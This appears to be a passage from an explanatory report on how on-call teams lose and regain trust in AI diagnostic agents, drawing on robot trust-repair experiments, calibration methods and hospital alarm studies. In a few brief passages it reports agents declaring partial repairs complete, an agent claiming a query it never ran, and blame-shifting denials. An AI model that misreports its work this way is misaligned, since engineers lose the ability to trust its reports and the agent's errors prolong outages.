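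These are different systems, so their results don't show that the alerts paused in 2020 would have saved anyone. They do show the risk of rejecting a whole category of tools because of one. A hospital that refused all automated alerts after a bad experience in 2020 might have missed a much better system three years later. Diagnostic agents are changing at least as fast, so a team's reasons for removing one in 2025 may no longer apply.

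Bruce (2026) reports in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* that before launching an AI tool, some health systems now design a way to shut it off. An on-call team could likewise decide in advance who can disable an agent and on what grounds, which would make it less likely that one person switches it off after a bad night.

### When switching off is the right decision

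Investigators look closely at alarm settings after a disaster, but nobody writes a report when a team disables a useless alarm and nothing goes wrong. The known cases are therefore mostly the ones that ended badly, so the accidents at Guam and on Deepwater Horizon do not show that switching off a noisy alarm is usually a mistake. The law professor Richard Nagareda, quoted by PBS, makes the related point that lawyers can appeal to the idea that any bad outcome must have been preventable.

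A fairer test is what people could have known when they made the decision. The hospital's pause in 2020 is fairly easy to defend, because there was an identifiable reason to think the model no longer suited its patients. The change at Guam is much harder to defend. Nuisance alerts may have justified adjusting the warning where they occurred, but the staff excluded nearly all the airspace from a warning meant to prevent crashes that could kill hundreds of people.

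The decision to switch off the sirens on Deepwater Horizon is hard to judge without knowing how often false alarms occurred and how quickly the people on watch could respond. Tired workers make mistakes, which is a reason to prevent false alarms at night, but it doesn't explain why the sirens should also be off during the day, when false alarms would disturb much less sleep.

The decision to switch off a diagnostic agent depends on whether it wastes more time than it saves and whether a smaller change would solve the problem. If nearly all of its wrong diagnoses concern one service, the team can exclude that service. If engineers object to the notifications but find some of the posts useful, moving the posts to a separate channel may be enough. Disabling the whole agent makes more sense if its errors are spread across many kinds of incident, engineers cannot spot them quickly, and nobody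 has time to improve it.

A team may also be right to disable an agent before it has strong evidence. If a few wrong diagnoses have each prolonged a serious outage, waiting for another 20 could prolong more. Disabling the agent is then a precaution, and the team has good reason to set a date for reviewing the decision because it still doesn't know how accurate the agent is.

### What a team can learn once the agent is silent

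An engineer who mutes an agent can still hear about its successes from colleagues who use it. If the whole team disables the agent, no one sees new diagnoses, so everyone's trust may stay low, as people's trust did when they steered the delivery robot themselves.

Teams can recover some of the evidence by replaying past incidents. *AI Doesn't Replace On-Call Judgment* describes a test of a new tool on three incidents with known causes, and the tool identified all three. One was an outside company's failure, which the tool correctly attributed to that company even though it could easily have blamed recent internal releases. But three incidents is a very small sample, and an agent that is right half the time would have a one-in-eight chance of getting all three right.

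The guide from incident.io recommends replaying five to ten closed incidents and looking for precision above 80%. Suppose an agent gives one diagnosis per incident and the team accepts it if at least eight of ten are right. An agent that is right only 60% of the time would still have about a 17% chance of passing. With 20 incidents and a pass mark of 16, that chance falls to about 5%. A team with one serious incident a month would need more than a year and a half to collect 20, unless it already had a good archive.

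A replay can also be easier than the original investigation. If the agent can read the incident channel, it may find messages in which the engineers worked out the answer, so the team has to hide anything written after the agent would have started. A replay can be harder if some logs have expired, and the agent may then fail a case it would have passed at the time.

Google collects evidence without relying on engineers to read the agent's posts. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe nightly tests that run agents on a changing set of recent real incidents. The tests score the proposed fix strictly. For example, a suggestion to "roll back" counts as correct only if it names the exact program and version. A language model grades the agent's reasoning separately, and human experts check a sample of the incidents to keep the automatic labels accurate.

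Few companies have the staff to build such a system, but a small team can do the most important part of it. After every incident, the team can record the confirmed cause and how long it took to find. The record is useful even while the agent is off, because the team can later test the same agent, a newer version or a competitor's product on those incidents.

Replays still can't fully show how much time the agent would have saved. Some engineers told RunLLM that they sometimes compared the agent's diagnosis with their own. They could see whether the two matched, but not whether reading the agent's diagnosis earlier would have shortened the outage, because even a correct diagnosis saves no time if it arrives after the engineer has found the fault.

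In one of the three replayed incidents, errors continued for ten hours before anyone noticed. *AI Doesn't Replace On-Call Judgment* argues that running the tool at any point in those ten hours would have revealed the cause in three minutes. But an engineer has to start the tool by pointing it at an incident channel, and during that time nobody knew there was an incident.

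## Whether apologies and explanations restore trust

Trust repair is anything said or done after an error to restore trust. The easiest kind to add is a message from the agent itself, because the developer doesn't have to make the agent more accurate. Only engineers who still read the agent's posts will see the message, so it has to work before the team mutes the agent. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with robots, not diagnostic agents.

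### What an agent could say after an error

Esterwood (2023), in *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction*, describes four common strategies and a theory of how each might work. An agent could also correct itself before anyone complains. In the hypothetical checkout incident, the agent blamed the 2:05 release when a reporting job had used up the database connections. It might then post one of these messages:

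| Strategy | Example | How it might restore trust |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry. The release was not the cause." | Encourages forgiveness |
| Explanation | "I never counted the open database connections." | Informs the engineer about what went wrong |
| Promise | "I will count connections before blaming a release." | Draws attention to the future |
| Denial | "The monitoring data I received was incomplete." | Moves the blame elsewhere, often falsely |
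| Self-correction | "My diagnosis was wrong. A reporting job is using all the connections." | Suggests that the agent can find its own mistakes |

The right message probably depends on what the engineer thinks went wrong. Researchers divide trustworthiness into ability, integrity (honesty and keeping to principles) and benevolence (goodwill toward the user). An engineer who blames the error on missing logs has little reason to doubt the agent's ability, so a true explanation may be enough. An engineer who thinks the agent reasons badly needs evidence that it has improved. If the agent claimed to have run a query it never ran, the engineer has reason to doubt everything it posts next, including the apology.

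Experiments partly support the idea that explanations restore trust. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Bai and Chen in which a robot strayed from a person's directions. Trust recovered best when the robot blamed outside circumstances and worst when it blamed a lack of integrity. *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) reports that an explanation repaired all three parts of trustworthiness after an error, but only the ability part after a deliberate choice. A wrong diagnosis is normally an error, so trust should be relatively easy to repair afterwards.

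### Three errors by a warehouse robot

In *Three Strikes and you are out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) tested whether messages still work when the errors continue. According to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023), 240 people took part. Each worked with a robot in a simulated warehouse to put ten boxes on a conveyor belt. The robot picked up a box, and the participant checked its serial number against a display. The pair earned a point for each correct box they put on the belt and lost a point for each incorrect one. When the robot picked the wrong box, it wasted time and reduced the points the pair could still earn.

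The robot made three such mistakes and followed them with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise, depending on the participant's group. None fully restored the robot's overall trustworthiness or its ratings for ability and integrity. Apologies, explanations and promises did about equally well and all restored its benevolence rating, while denials did worst on every measure.

Participants apparently accepted that the robot meant well but still doubted that it could do the job. On-call engineers mainly need an agent to be competent, so regaining trust only in its intentions would be a modest success for them. The experiment also measured what people said about the robot, not whether they would have kept using it.

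Restoring trust with these messages was difficult because a robot that picks three wrong boxes in a ten-box job is unreliable. Anyone who rated its ability as highly as before would have been ignoring good evidence. Webb and colleagues add that the mistakes may have come too close together for trust to recover between them.

Esterwood and Robert measured trustworthiness only once, so they could not tell whether an apology had worked after the first mistake and then worn off. In a separate study that measured trust after each of three mistakes, Esterwood found that the messages had a significant effect only after the second mistake. The "three strikes" in the paper's title is therefore not a measured threshold.

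*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, reports that apologies, explanations and promises do less to restore perceived ability and integrity as errors accumulate. It also reports that a broken promise reduces trust more than a simpler message followed by another error. Promises are particularly risky for a diagnostic agent, which may have no way to keep them. If the agent retains nothing from one incident to the next, it will make the same mistake again unless a person changes its instructions.

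Messages meant to repair trust in a robot have only a small effect on average. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes Esterwood and Robert's meta-analysis of 22 studies with 3,763 participants, all of which compared a repair message with no message. Apologies and explanations worked best. The overall effect was statistically significant, but Esterwood called it "so small that it's not practically meaningful."

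### An apology with a sad face

Naderi and colleagues' experiment with a four-legged robot shows which parts of trust an apology affects. After each failure, the robot displayed a sad face, apologized and asked for a second chance. The 30 students rated their trust from 0 to 100:

| Task | After success | After failure | After apology | Lost trust recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering bricks | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 44% |
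| Counting bricks and reporting the number | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 38% |

Of the two tasks, counting is closer to diagnosis, because the robot supplies information that someone else acts on. In both tasks, most of the recovery in trust came from ratings of how friendly and communicative the robot was. Ratings of its competence recovered only partly, much as in the warehouse.

Naderi and colleagues had no group that saw a failure without an apology, so some of the recovery may have happened anyway. They also asked whether participants would give the robot another chance at a similar task. After the first failure and apology, 90% agreed, but only 63% did after the second. Stated intent is closer to behaviour than a trust rating, but the answer had no consequences for the participants.

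However, trust fell further after the first apology among the five participants with the most negative attitudes toward robots. Several sceptical participants said that on a noisy building site, under time pressure, they would rather have immediate action than an apology. Five people are too few to establish a pattern, but an engineer may well have the same preference during an outage.

### Reasons and excuses

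Webb and colleagues tested an explanation given when trust was at risk. In their firefighting game, 38 people searched a burning building with a robot that helped them put out the larger fires. Halfway through, the robot declined to come when called. It told half the participants "I'm busy" and the other half that it first had to help someone evacuate. After 30 seconds it was available again and worked as before.

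Stated trust, rated from 1 to 10, dropped sharply in both groups, to 4.26 without the explanation and 4.74 with it. By the end of the game, it had recovered to 6.21 without the explanation and to 7.89 with it, almost the same as the latter group's rating of 7.95 before the refusal. The explanation did little to prevent the initial drop but seems to have helped trust recover.

A longer questionnaire gives weaker support. Scores fell by 6.35 points without the explanation and by 5.79 with it. Only the first decline was statistically significant, which the researchers treat as evidence for the explanation, but the two declines are nearly the same size. The robot also had a good reason for refusing and had made no mistake, unlike an agent that blamed the wrong release.

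Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, compared three kinds of apology for chatbot errors. These were a bare "I'm sorry", an apology with an explanation, and an apology that dwelt on the harm to the user. In the study, 162 people read invented conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake, and chose between two apologies, each followed by a correct answer. The study measured only which apology people preferred, since they had not suffered the error and did not have to rely on the chatbot afterward.

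Overall, people preferred the explanation. The preference was clear when the chatbot had given the wrong time for a booking, but not when it had invented a research paper. One reason may be that for the booking, the chatbot identified a specific oversight that users can watch for, the difference in time zones. For the invented paper, it said only that it generates answers from patterns in its training data without checking them, which could apply to any answer.

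Explanations can also annoy people. About 12% of those who rejected an explanatory apology said it made excuses or shifted the blame, and about 19% complained of unnecessary information. Of those who chose the bare apology, 61% liked that it was short. An engineer handling an incident at 3 a.m. would probably also prefer a short apology, so a full explanation may be more useful afterward.

### What people do after the message

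People's trust ratings can contradict their behaviour. In *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025), people playing a game trusted a robot with a modern synthetic voice more than one with the default robot voice, but in questionnaires they reported trusting the default voice more. An agent's apology could likewise improve its ratings without leading anyone to use it more.

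Mangalindan and colleagues' delivery experiment is more informative here, because the researchers estimated trust from whether people sent the robot out alone. After each failed delivery, the robot gave one of four messages, with different effects on trust:

| Event | Chance that high trust stayed high | Chance that low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure, long explanation | 74% | 10% |
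| Failure, apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| Failure, denial | 88% | 0% |
| Success | 100% | 21% |

The long explanations described both the fault and the remedy. In one, a smudge on the camera had confused the robot and a staff member had since cleaned the lens. Of all the messages, these were the most likely to restore low trust, but a successful delivery was about twice as likely to do so. The estimates are rough because they come from only 16 people.

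Denial best preserved high trust in this experiment but did worst in the warehouse, probably because people there could see that the serial number was wrong, so a denial contradicted what they saw. In the delivery experiment, people could not check the robot's claim that someone had given it the wrong room information. On-call engineers usually know enough about an incident by the postmortem to recognize a false denial. A true denial, such as a report that the monitoring system had stopped recording data, could help them find a real problem.

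### Correcting itself or being corrected

Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, tested whether it matters who corrects an error. They recruited 120 people to chat with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which made a false health claim, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either Drew, a web page or a second chatbot presented as an expert corrected the claim.

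All three corrections reduced belief in the claim by about the same amount. But participants rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when Drew corrected itself, 4.79 when the expert chatbot made the correction, and 4.76 when the web page did. The gap in ratings of Drew's expertise was similar. Some participants took the self-correction as a sign of honesty, and others as evidence that the chatbot could learn.

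Sen and Lee's evidence supports the claim that a chatbot correcting itself did better than one corrected by another source. It doesn't establish their broader conclusion that self-correction avoided damage to the chatbot's credibility. They measured stated trust only at the end and had no group that saw no error, so trust in the chatbot may still have fallen. They also tested only one error.

A diagnostic agent could correct itself if it kept investigating after its first post. A correction after two minutes might also prevent a needless rollback, which an apology can't undo. But the agent has to notice its mistake, and Fu and colleagues' tests suggest that it often won't, since agents that had made only a partial repair usually declared the job complete. The correction would then come from an engineer or the postmortem, as it came from the web page and the expert in the experiment. Drew's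 correction was also always right. An agent that replaced one wrong diagnosis with another might lose more trust than one that stayed silent.

### How far this reaches on-call work

Few of these participants resembled on-call engineers. They were mostly students or people recruited online. They lost a few points or were briefly delayed by the errors, and had little reason to care about the tool after the session. An engineer who has lost 40 minutes of an outage to a wrong diagnosis has more to forgive, and can mute the agent instead of waiting for it to improve.

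Apologies and explanations should also be less persuasive to experts. An engineer can look at the failed investigation and judge whether the explanation is plausible, which most participants could not do. This may make a good explanation more convincing and a vague one less so. The researchers wrote the explanations in these experiments, whereas a real agent would have to generate its own. Its account of why it failed is another diagnosis, which could also be wrong.

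Apologies that depend on a face or voice probably lose some of their effect when posted as text in an incident channel. Sen and Lee's chatbot communicated in text, but it built rapport through small talk during part of a 15-minute conversation, which an agent posting during an outage could not do. Messages restore goodwill more easily than belief in the tool's ability, and this finding is the most likely to carry over because it appeared with different robots and tasks.

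*Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 106 papers and recommends both acknowledging a mistake and explaining what went wrong. This seems reasonable for an on-call team, because both fit in two sentences and the explanation may help with the next incident. The evidence gives little reason to expect this approach to win back engineers who have already stopped using the agent.

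### When an apology works too well

A successful apology can lead people to trust a tool more than they should. In the delivery experiment, the robots' success rate never improved, even though some of their messages included a promise that the mistake would not happen again. Steering a robot earned more points on average than sending it out alone, but people with high trust still sent it out alone in all of the simple deliveries and 91% of the complex ones. A message that preserved their trust therefore encouraged them to keep making the worse choice. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denials that deceive people or shift the blame from a robot that is at fault.

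An apology can lose an on-call team time if it persuades engineers to stop checking an agent's diagnoses. In the earlier break-even example, a right diagnosis saves 20 minutes, a wrong one wastes 40 and a check takes five. If the agent is right 70% of the time and checks expose every error, an engineer who checks every diagnosis saves an average of nine minutes on each. If the engineer stops checking after an apology, the average saving falls to two minutes, even though the agent's accuracy has not changed.

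The same apology could help a team that trusts its agent too little. If the agent is right 90% of the time and the engineer has stopped reading its posts, an apology that persuades the engineer to read and check them again would save 13 minutes per diagnosis. The apology's value depends on whether the engineer trusted the agent too much or too little beforehand, and a team with no record of the agent's accuracy cannot tell which.

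Explanations carry some of the same risk, as Dzindolet and colleagues' studies of students and their aids showed. A message such as "I have learned from this mistake" is especially risky, because it encourages engineers to check less without telling them when to expect the next error. Esterwood advises that a robot should master a task before it tries to repair trust. By that standard, an agent should not post such a message until someone has confirmed that it no longer makes the mistake.

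## Regaining trust by changing the tool and how it is deployed

Changing an agent can make its next diagnosis more accurate, which an apology cannot do. A team can also change when and where the agent posts. Researchers have often measured whether such changes improve a tool's output, but less often whether people trust the tool more afterward. Few of their studies began with people who had already lost trust in the tool.

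### Confidence scores from a second model

Agents tend to overestimate their own success, so a developer may prefer a different model to score each diagnosis. *PACE-LM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposed an early way to do this for cloud outages. The second model receives the incident description, the proposed root cause, and records of similar past incidents with their causes. It first judges whether those records provide enough evidence to assess the new incident, then rates the proposed cause against them. An optimization step combines the two scores into one.

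Suppose the shop in the checkout example has had four earlier outages in which a reporting job used up the database connections. The second model would have plenty of past cases for comparison and should give a low rating to a diagnosis that blames the new release. If the shop had never had a similar outage, the first score should be low, and the engineer would know that past incidents don't help here.

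All the method needs from the agent is the text of its diagnosis, so a company can use it even if the vendor keeps the agent's workings secret. But it requires a good archive of past incidents, which a young company may not have.

The usual measure of such scores is expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

To compute it, a team sorts its n diagnoses into bins by confidence. |B_m| is the number of diagnoses in bin m, acc(B_m) is the share of them that were right, and conf(B_m) is their average confidence. The result is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with larger bins counting for more. Here is an invented agent with 100 diagnoses:

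| Average confidence in the bin | Diagnoses | Right | Gap | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 (80%) | 10 points | 5 points |
| 70% | 30 | 15 (50%) | 20 points | 6 points |
| 30% | 20 | 8 (40%) | 10 points | 2 points |

The expected calibration error is 13 points. The agent is overconfident in the first two bins and underconfident in the third, but the formula treats both kinds of gap alike. A team worried about confident errors should look at the top bin separately, because it contains ten of them.

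A small team can't measure this error well. If a perfectly calibrated agent gives only two diagnoses with 70% confidence, the share that is right can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The gap between that share and 70% will average about 29 points through chance alone.

Zhang and colleagues reported that their method produced calibrated scores, but the diagnoses came from models that are now out of date. GPT-4, the best of them, was right in 43.4% of cases, and the others in 22% to 31%. The more recent 2026 trial tested scores from other models and found that physicians reasoned better when they saw accuracy ratings averaged from three language models. It measured how people used the scores, which calibration error does not measure.

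Neither study tested whether better scores restore trust in an agent once people have lost it. The closest evidence comes from Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game, where people's bets stayed low for the remaining 45 questions after five confident errors, even though the scores had become informative again.

### Abstaining when the evidence is weak

A developer can also make an agent abstain below a chosen level of confidence. A higher level makes more of the posted diagnoses right, but fewer incidents get one. The table below applies this to the same 100 diagnoses. It uses the earlier break-even figures, in which a right diagnosis saves 20 minutes, a wrong one wastes 40 unless the check exposes it, and each check takes five:

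| Bins the agent posts | Posts | Right | Time saved if checks expose no errors | Time saved if checks expose all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% only | 50 | 40 (80%) | 2.5 hours | 9.2 hours |
| 90% and 70% | 80 | 55 (69%) | −5 hours | 11.7 hours |
| All three | 100 | 63 (63%) | −12 hours | 12.7 hours |

An agent should post only its most confident diagnoses if engineers can't spot its errors. If they can spot every error, the agent saves the most time by posting everything, because withholding diagnoses would deprive them of useful leads. The right confidence threshold therefore depends on the agent and on how well the team's dashboards help engineers check its diagnoses.

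Abstention also requires informative scores, and GPT-4.1's were no better than chance in the puzzle game studied by Poelitz and colleagues.

An agent that abstains can still be useful. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes an agent at Amazon Web Services that answers customers' questions only when its confidence is high. Otherwise, it is instructed to suggest areas to investigate and ask an on-call engineer to review the ticket.

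In *To Copilot and Beyond*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) analysed what 860 Microsoft developers wanted from AI tools. For code review, developers asked for a tool that stops and reports what it cannot do instead of making assumptions. These were stated wishes, however, and an engineer might feel differently about an agent that abstained in most of the difficult outages.

### Evidence that takes seconds to check

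An agent can be less accurate and still be worth using if engineers can check its answers quickly, and one way to speed up checking is to print figures that they can look up. The Huawei tool in *Log-Insight* does this. It samples the logs, sorts the entries into failures and successes, and flags any value that appears in more than 1% of the failures and is more than three times as common there as among the successes. A language model then uses the flagged values and a summary of the log messages to write a ranked list of possible causes.

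In one example, a single server address appeared in 15.3% of the error entries and in none of the successful ones. The report prints both percentages exactly as the tool calculated them, and an engineer can confirm them with a database query in under 30 seconds.

In the checkout example, servers both with and without the new release were failing, so the new version would have been about as common among the successes as among the failures. The tool would therefore have had no basis for flagging it.

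The Huawei team ran the tool ten times on each of 11 past incidents. The right cause was among the first three hypotheses in more than 90% of the 110 runs and was missing altogether in four. In two of those four, the statistics had singled out the right cause, but the language model gave it too little weight. The model tended to do this when another explanation made a more interesting story.

The percentages in a report show which values occur with the failures, not what caused them, so an engineer could confirm every percentage and still follow a wrong diagnosis. The researchers also warn that slow performance may leave no such pattern in the logs. Performance faults were the hardest for the agents that Wang and colleagues tested, so this evidence may be missing when engineers need it most.

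In feedback, Huawei's operations team named these figures as the main reason engineers adopted the tool. Even when the engineers trusted the conclusion, they used the figures to decide what to investigate next. The researchers do not report how many engineers used the tool or how often. They tested a version without the statistics, which was worse at ranking the right cause near the top, but they compared only the quality of the reports, not whether engineers adopted them. The engineers were wary of a new tool, not returning to one that had misled them, so their feedback is evidence that checkable figures help build trust, which may be easier than restoring it.

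Many other engineers say they want this kind of evidence. Of the 101 Microsoft developers who gave substantive answers about infrastructure and operations, about 41% wanted AI to collect related logs, recent changes and similar past faults into a short brief during an incident, so that they could spend their time on judgment instead of gathering evidence.

*What Should I Do?* (Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2026) derives guidelines from the same survey, and 258 developers at Microsoft, GitHub and the drug company Pfizer rated them a year later. One guideline is that developers should demand that AI cite verifiable evidence and state its uncertainty. Of those who answered yes or no, 99% wanted to adopt it, and 97% wanted to adopt a similar guideline for routine operations work.

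In a Grafana Labs survey of 1,363 practitioners (2026), 95% said it was important for AI to show its reasoning. Agreeing with this is easy, so the figure is weak evidence of how many engineers would read that reasoning during an overnight incident.

### Graded alarms

A yes-or-no alarm gives the same signal for a near certainty and a faint suspicion. A graded alarm, which researchers also call a likelihood alarm, has two or more levels. The detector in the earlier base-rate example raised 116 alarms, of which 18 were true. Suppose it marked the 20 strongest ones red and the rest yellow:

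| Level | Alarms | True | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Yellow | 96 | 6 | 6% |

The detector is no more accurate than before, but an engineer can now respond to the red alarms at once and look at the yellow ones later. However, six real problems will have to wait, and a busy engineer may never get to them.

Wiczorek and Manzey compared graded alarms with yes-or-no alarms in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014), in which people responded to alerts while doing another task. Those with graded alarms reported more trust, followed the alerts more often and did better at both tasks. When people could check the alerts against raw data, they handled them better with either type of alarm. Checking hurt their performance on the other task only if they had the yes-or-no alarm.

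This is one of the few experiments in which a design change improved both performance and stated trust. However, it compared two systems, not the same people before and after they lost trust, so a team that added levels to an alarm it had muted for months might benefit less.

### Shadow mode and a threshold for posting

In shadow mode, an agent investigates real incidents but the engineers on duty do not see its diagnoses. After each incident, someone compares the stored diagnosis with the confirmed cause. This tests the agent on live data, as in normal use, without its errors misleading the engineers.

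The team can set a precision threshold, the share of diagnoses that must be right before the agent may post. Suppose the threshold is 75%, the break-even accuracy from the earlier example when checks expose no errors. Getting 27 of 30 diagnoses right (90%) would not be enough to show that the agent meets it, because the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 73% to 98%. With 28 right, the interval would start at 78%, above the threshold. A team with one incident a week would need seven months to collect 30 diagnoses. If its checks exposed every error, the break-even accuracy would be only 25%, and the team could let the agent post much sooner.

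RWJBarnabas Health, a group of hospitals in New Jersey, tested an alert system in stages. The system uses a model from the software company Epic that scores each patient's risk of sudden decline from 0 to 100. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a committee formed in February 2023 checked how often the alerts fired and whether they flagged the right patients. It corrected the system's oversensitivity and set three levels: green up to 30, yellow from 31 to 59, and red from 60. A pilot began at one hospital in May 2023, and three more hospitals tested the system later that year. The whole group began using it in March 2024.

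Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study in which staff in some hospital units received alerts, while the system hid them from staff in other units. Patients in the units with visible alerts were more likely to get drugs to support the heart and circulation, and less likely to die within 30 days. A software company with several on-call teams could show the agent's posts to some teams and hide them from others to learn whether the posts shorten outages, which it can't learn by counting correct diagnoses.

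Shadow mode cannot restore trust on its own, because engineers see none of the agent's successes. After each incident, a team could publish the agent's hidden diagnosis next to the confirmed cause. Engineers would then see the right diagnoses as well as the wrong ones, without having to act on any of them. This might help a team that muted its agent after a few errors, but the approach appears to be untested.

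### Narrow scope, an owner and some control

When the agent starts to post, the team can limit it to the kinds of incidents it handles well. For example, the team could let it post about configuration mistakes but not slow networks. Nobody knows for certain what kind of incident it is before diagnosing it, so the team may have to decide when the agent can post based on the type of alert or the affected service.

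A team can also suppress posts that would be useless even if correct. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reports that the hospital group's system sends no alert if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has triggered a rapid-response or sepsis alert within the past six hours. Similar rules might stop a diagnostic agent from posting once an engineer has recorded the cause, or if the agent has already posted about the same fault.

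Users are often the first to notice which rules are missing. At Duke University's health system, nurses on a response team helped adjust a similar alert after its launch. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, the changes lengthened the pause between repeated alerts from four hours to six and excluded patients on comfort care.

These changes need an owner with the authority to make them. In *Designing for Health*, Joseph (2026) interviews the physician Hasan Ahmad about alert fatigue at Parkview, a health system that treated it as a patient safety problem. Parkview set up a process to list and evaluate its decision-support tools, and to change or retire them. The owner of a diagnostic agent could similarly review its errors, adjust its threshold and remove posts that nobody uses.

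Engineers may also be more willing to use an agent if they can change its output. In a follow-up paper, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts. In the final version, published in 2018, the size of the adjustment allowed made little difference. People who had been able to adjust the forecasts were also more likely to think the algorithm was better than they were, and to choose it again later.

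These results come closer to restoring trust than most, because people often reject an algorithm once they learn that it makes errors, and a little control reduced that rejection. But engineers can't adjust a root cause by a few points the way they could adjust a forecast. The nearest equivalent might be to let them reject one hypothesis and have the agent continue from there, or correct the instructions that caused the error.

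### Seventeen weeks at Amazon

D'Antonio and Xie studied what happened when engineers could correct an agent's instructions. The study covered eight on-call engineers and 232 tickets. The researchers count each ticket as an incident, although one incident could produce several tickets. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025. It consulted the team's runbook and commented on each new ticket, typically within 36 seconds. Each comment gave a root cause, the supporting evidence, a way to verify the fix, and a confidence level of high, medium or low.

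In the second phase of the study, the agent also reviewed each ticket after the engineers had resolved it. It compared its first comment with what had solved the problem and suggested changes to the runbook, which the engineers could accept or reject. They caught at least one bad suggestion, a step involving a log file that did not exist. Because the agent consulted the runbook first, the changes they accepted could improve its later diagnoses.

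The researchers saw a downward trend in resolution times, but their figures are too erratic to establish one:

| Automatic alarm tickets | Tickets | Average time to resolve |
|---|---|---|
| First phase, week 3 | 11 | 12.9 days |
| First phase, week 8 | 9 | 0.7 days |
| Second phase, week 6 | 20 | 1.0 days |
| Second phase, week 7 | 26 | 8.8 days |
| Whole first phase | 68 | 4.2 days |
| Whole second phase | 135 | 4.7 days |

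Tickets took slightly longer to close on average in the second phase than in the first, and the study has no figures from before the agent was introduced. A ticket can also stay open for days after the service has recovered. D'Antonio and Xie acknowledge they would have preferred to measure time to diagnosis, which their ticketing system did not record.

The study did not measure trust either. At the end, the team wanted to adopt the system for the long term, and other teams were interested. This suggests that the engineers found it useful, but they had not lost trust in it beforehand.

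### Fewer false alarms in intensive care

Intensive care units provide a better test of recovery, because nurses there have often worked with false alarms for years. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient to Improve* (Sowan, Gomez and colleagues, 2016) reports the results of a later attempt to fix the problem in the transplant and cardiac unit described earlier, where nearly all the nurses agreed that nuisance alarms reduce trust. The unit changed the default settings for 17 parameters on its heart monitors. It turned off several kinds of alarm, made the oxygen alarm wait for a ten-second average, and retrained the nurses.

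Alarms fell by about a third, from 87.9 to 59.2 per patient per day, but the nurses' attitudes barely changed. Of the 39 nurses, 24 completed surveys both before and after the change. The number who agreed with each statement changed by at most six, and almost all still agreed that nuisance alarms were frequent and reduced trust. Half of them wanted more training on the monitors.

One likely reason is that the nurses still heard too many alarms. At 59 a day, each patient's monitor sounded about once every 24 minutes. Blood pressure alarms, the most common kind, fell only from 38 to 34 per patient per day. The second survey began only about two weeks after the change, which may have been too soon for trust to recover. On-call engineers might likewise notice little difference if a vendor eliminated a third of an agent's errors but left the most common kind.

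Nurses' behaviour changed more in an Iranian intensive care unit. Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, wrote a manual on managing alarms and taught it to 60 nurses in workshops. They observed the unit for 100 hours before the training and 100 hours afterward:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 694 | 522 |
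| False alarms | 552 (80%) | 255 (49%) |
| Alarms that nurses answered | 299 (43%) | 324 (62%) |
| Alarms that nobody answered | 298 (43%) | 175 (34%) |

Nurses may have answered a larger share of alarms mainly because they had fewer to deal with, although the higher response rate also looks like the cry-wolf effect in reverse. The total number of alarms fell by 172, while the number that nurses answered rose by only 25. Nurses also seem to have taken over some of the work of nursing assistants, who answered 68 alarms before the training and 19 after it. The researchers did not ask the nurses whether they trusted the alarms more.

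In 1995 Bliss, Dunn and Fuller tested two ways to reverse the cry-wolf effect by getting people to respond to more alarms. Response rates matter to hospitals because a patient can die if an alarm goes unanswered. But people may respond more often because of a new rule or a recent workshop, even if they trust the alarms no more than before.

### Hospital alerts that went with fewer deaths

The staged rollout at RWJBarnabas produced the alerts that Nahass and colleagues studied. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* gives the figures for 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals:

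| | Before the alerts | With the alerts |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients who died in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |
| High-risk stays with a call to the rapid response team | 25.3% | 37.5% |

The odds of death were 18% lower after adjustment for differences in risk. Transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly, so the additional calls did not overload those units. Red alerts went to the phones of the rapid response team, whose job was to act on them, rather than to the patient's own nurse or doctor, so bedside staff had fewer interruptions.

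The hospitals did not assign the alerts at random, so something else may have contributed to the fall in deaths. For example, RWJBarnabas was finishing its move to Epic's electronic records in 2024. The researchers credit the combination of staff training, greater awareness and alerts, not the model alone.

The model is only moderately accurate. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports on a meta-analysis in which it had an average AUROC of 0.79. This means the model gives a patient who deteriorates a higher score than one who does not about 79% of the time. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested older versions of its models. If a model of this quality helped reduce deaths, the way the hospitals used it probably mattered a great deal.

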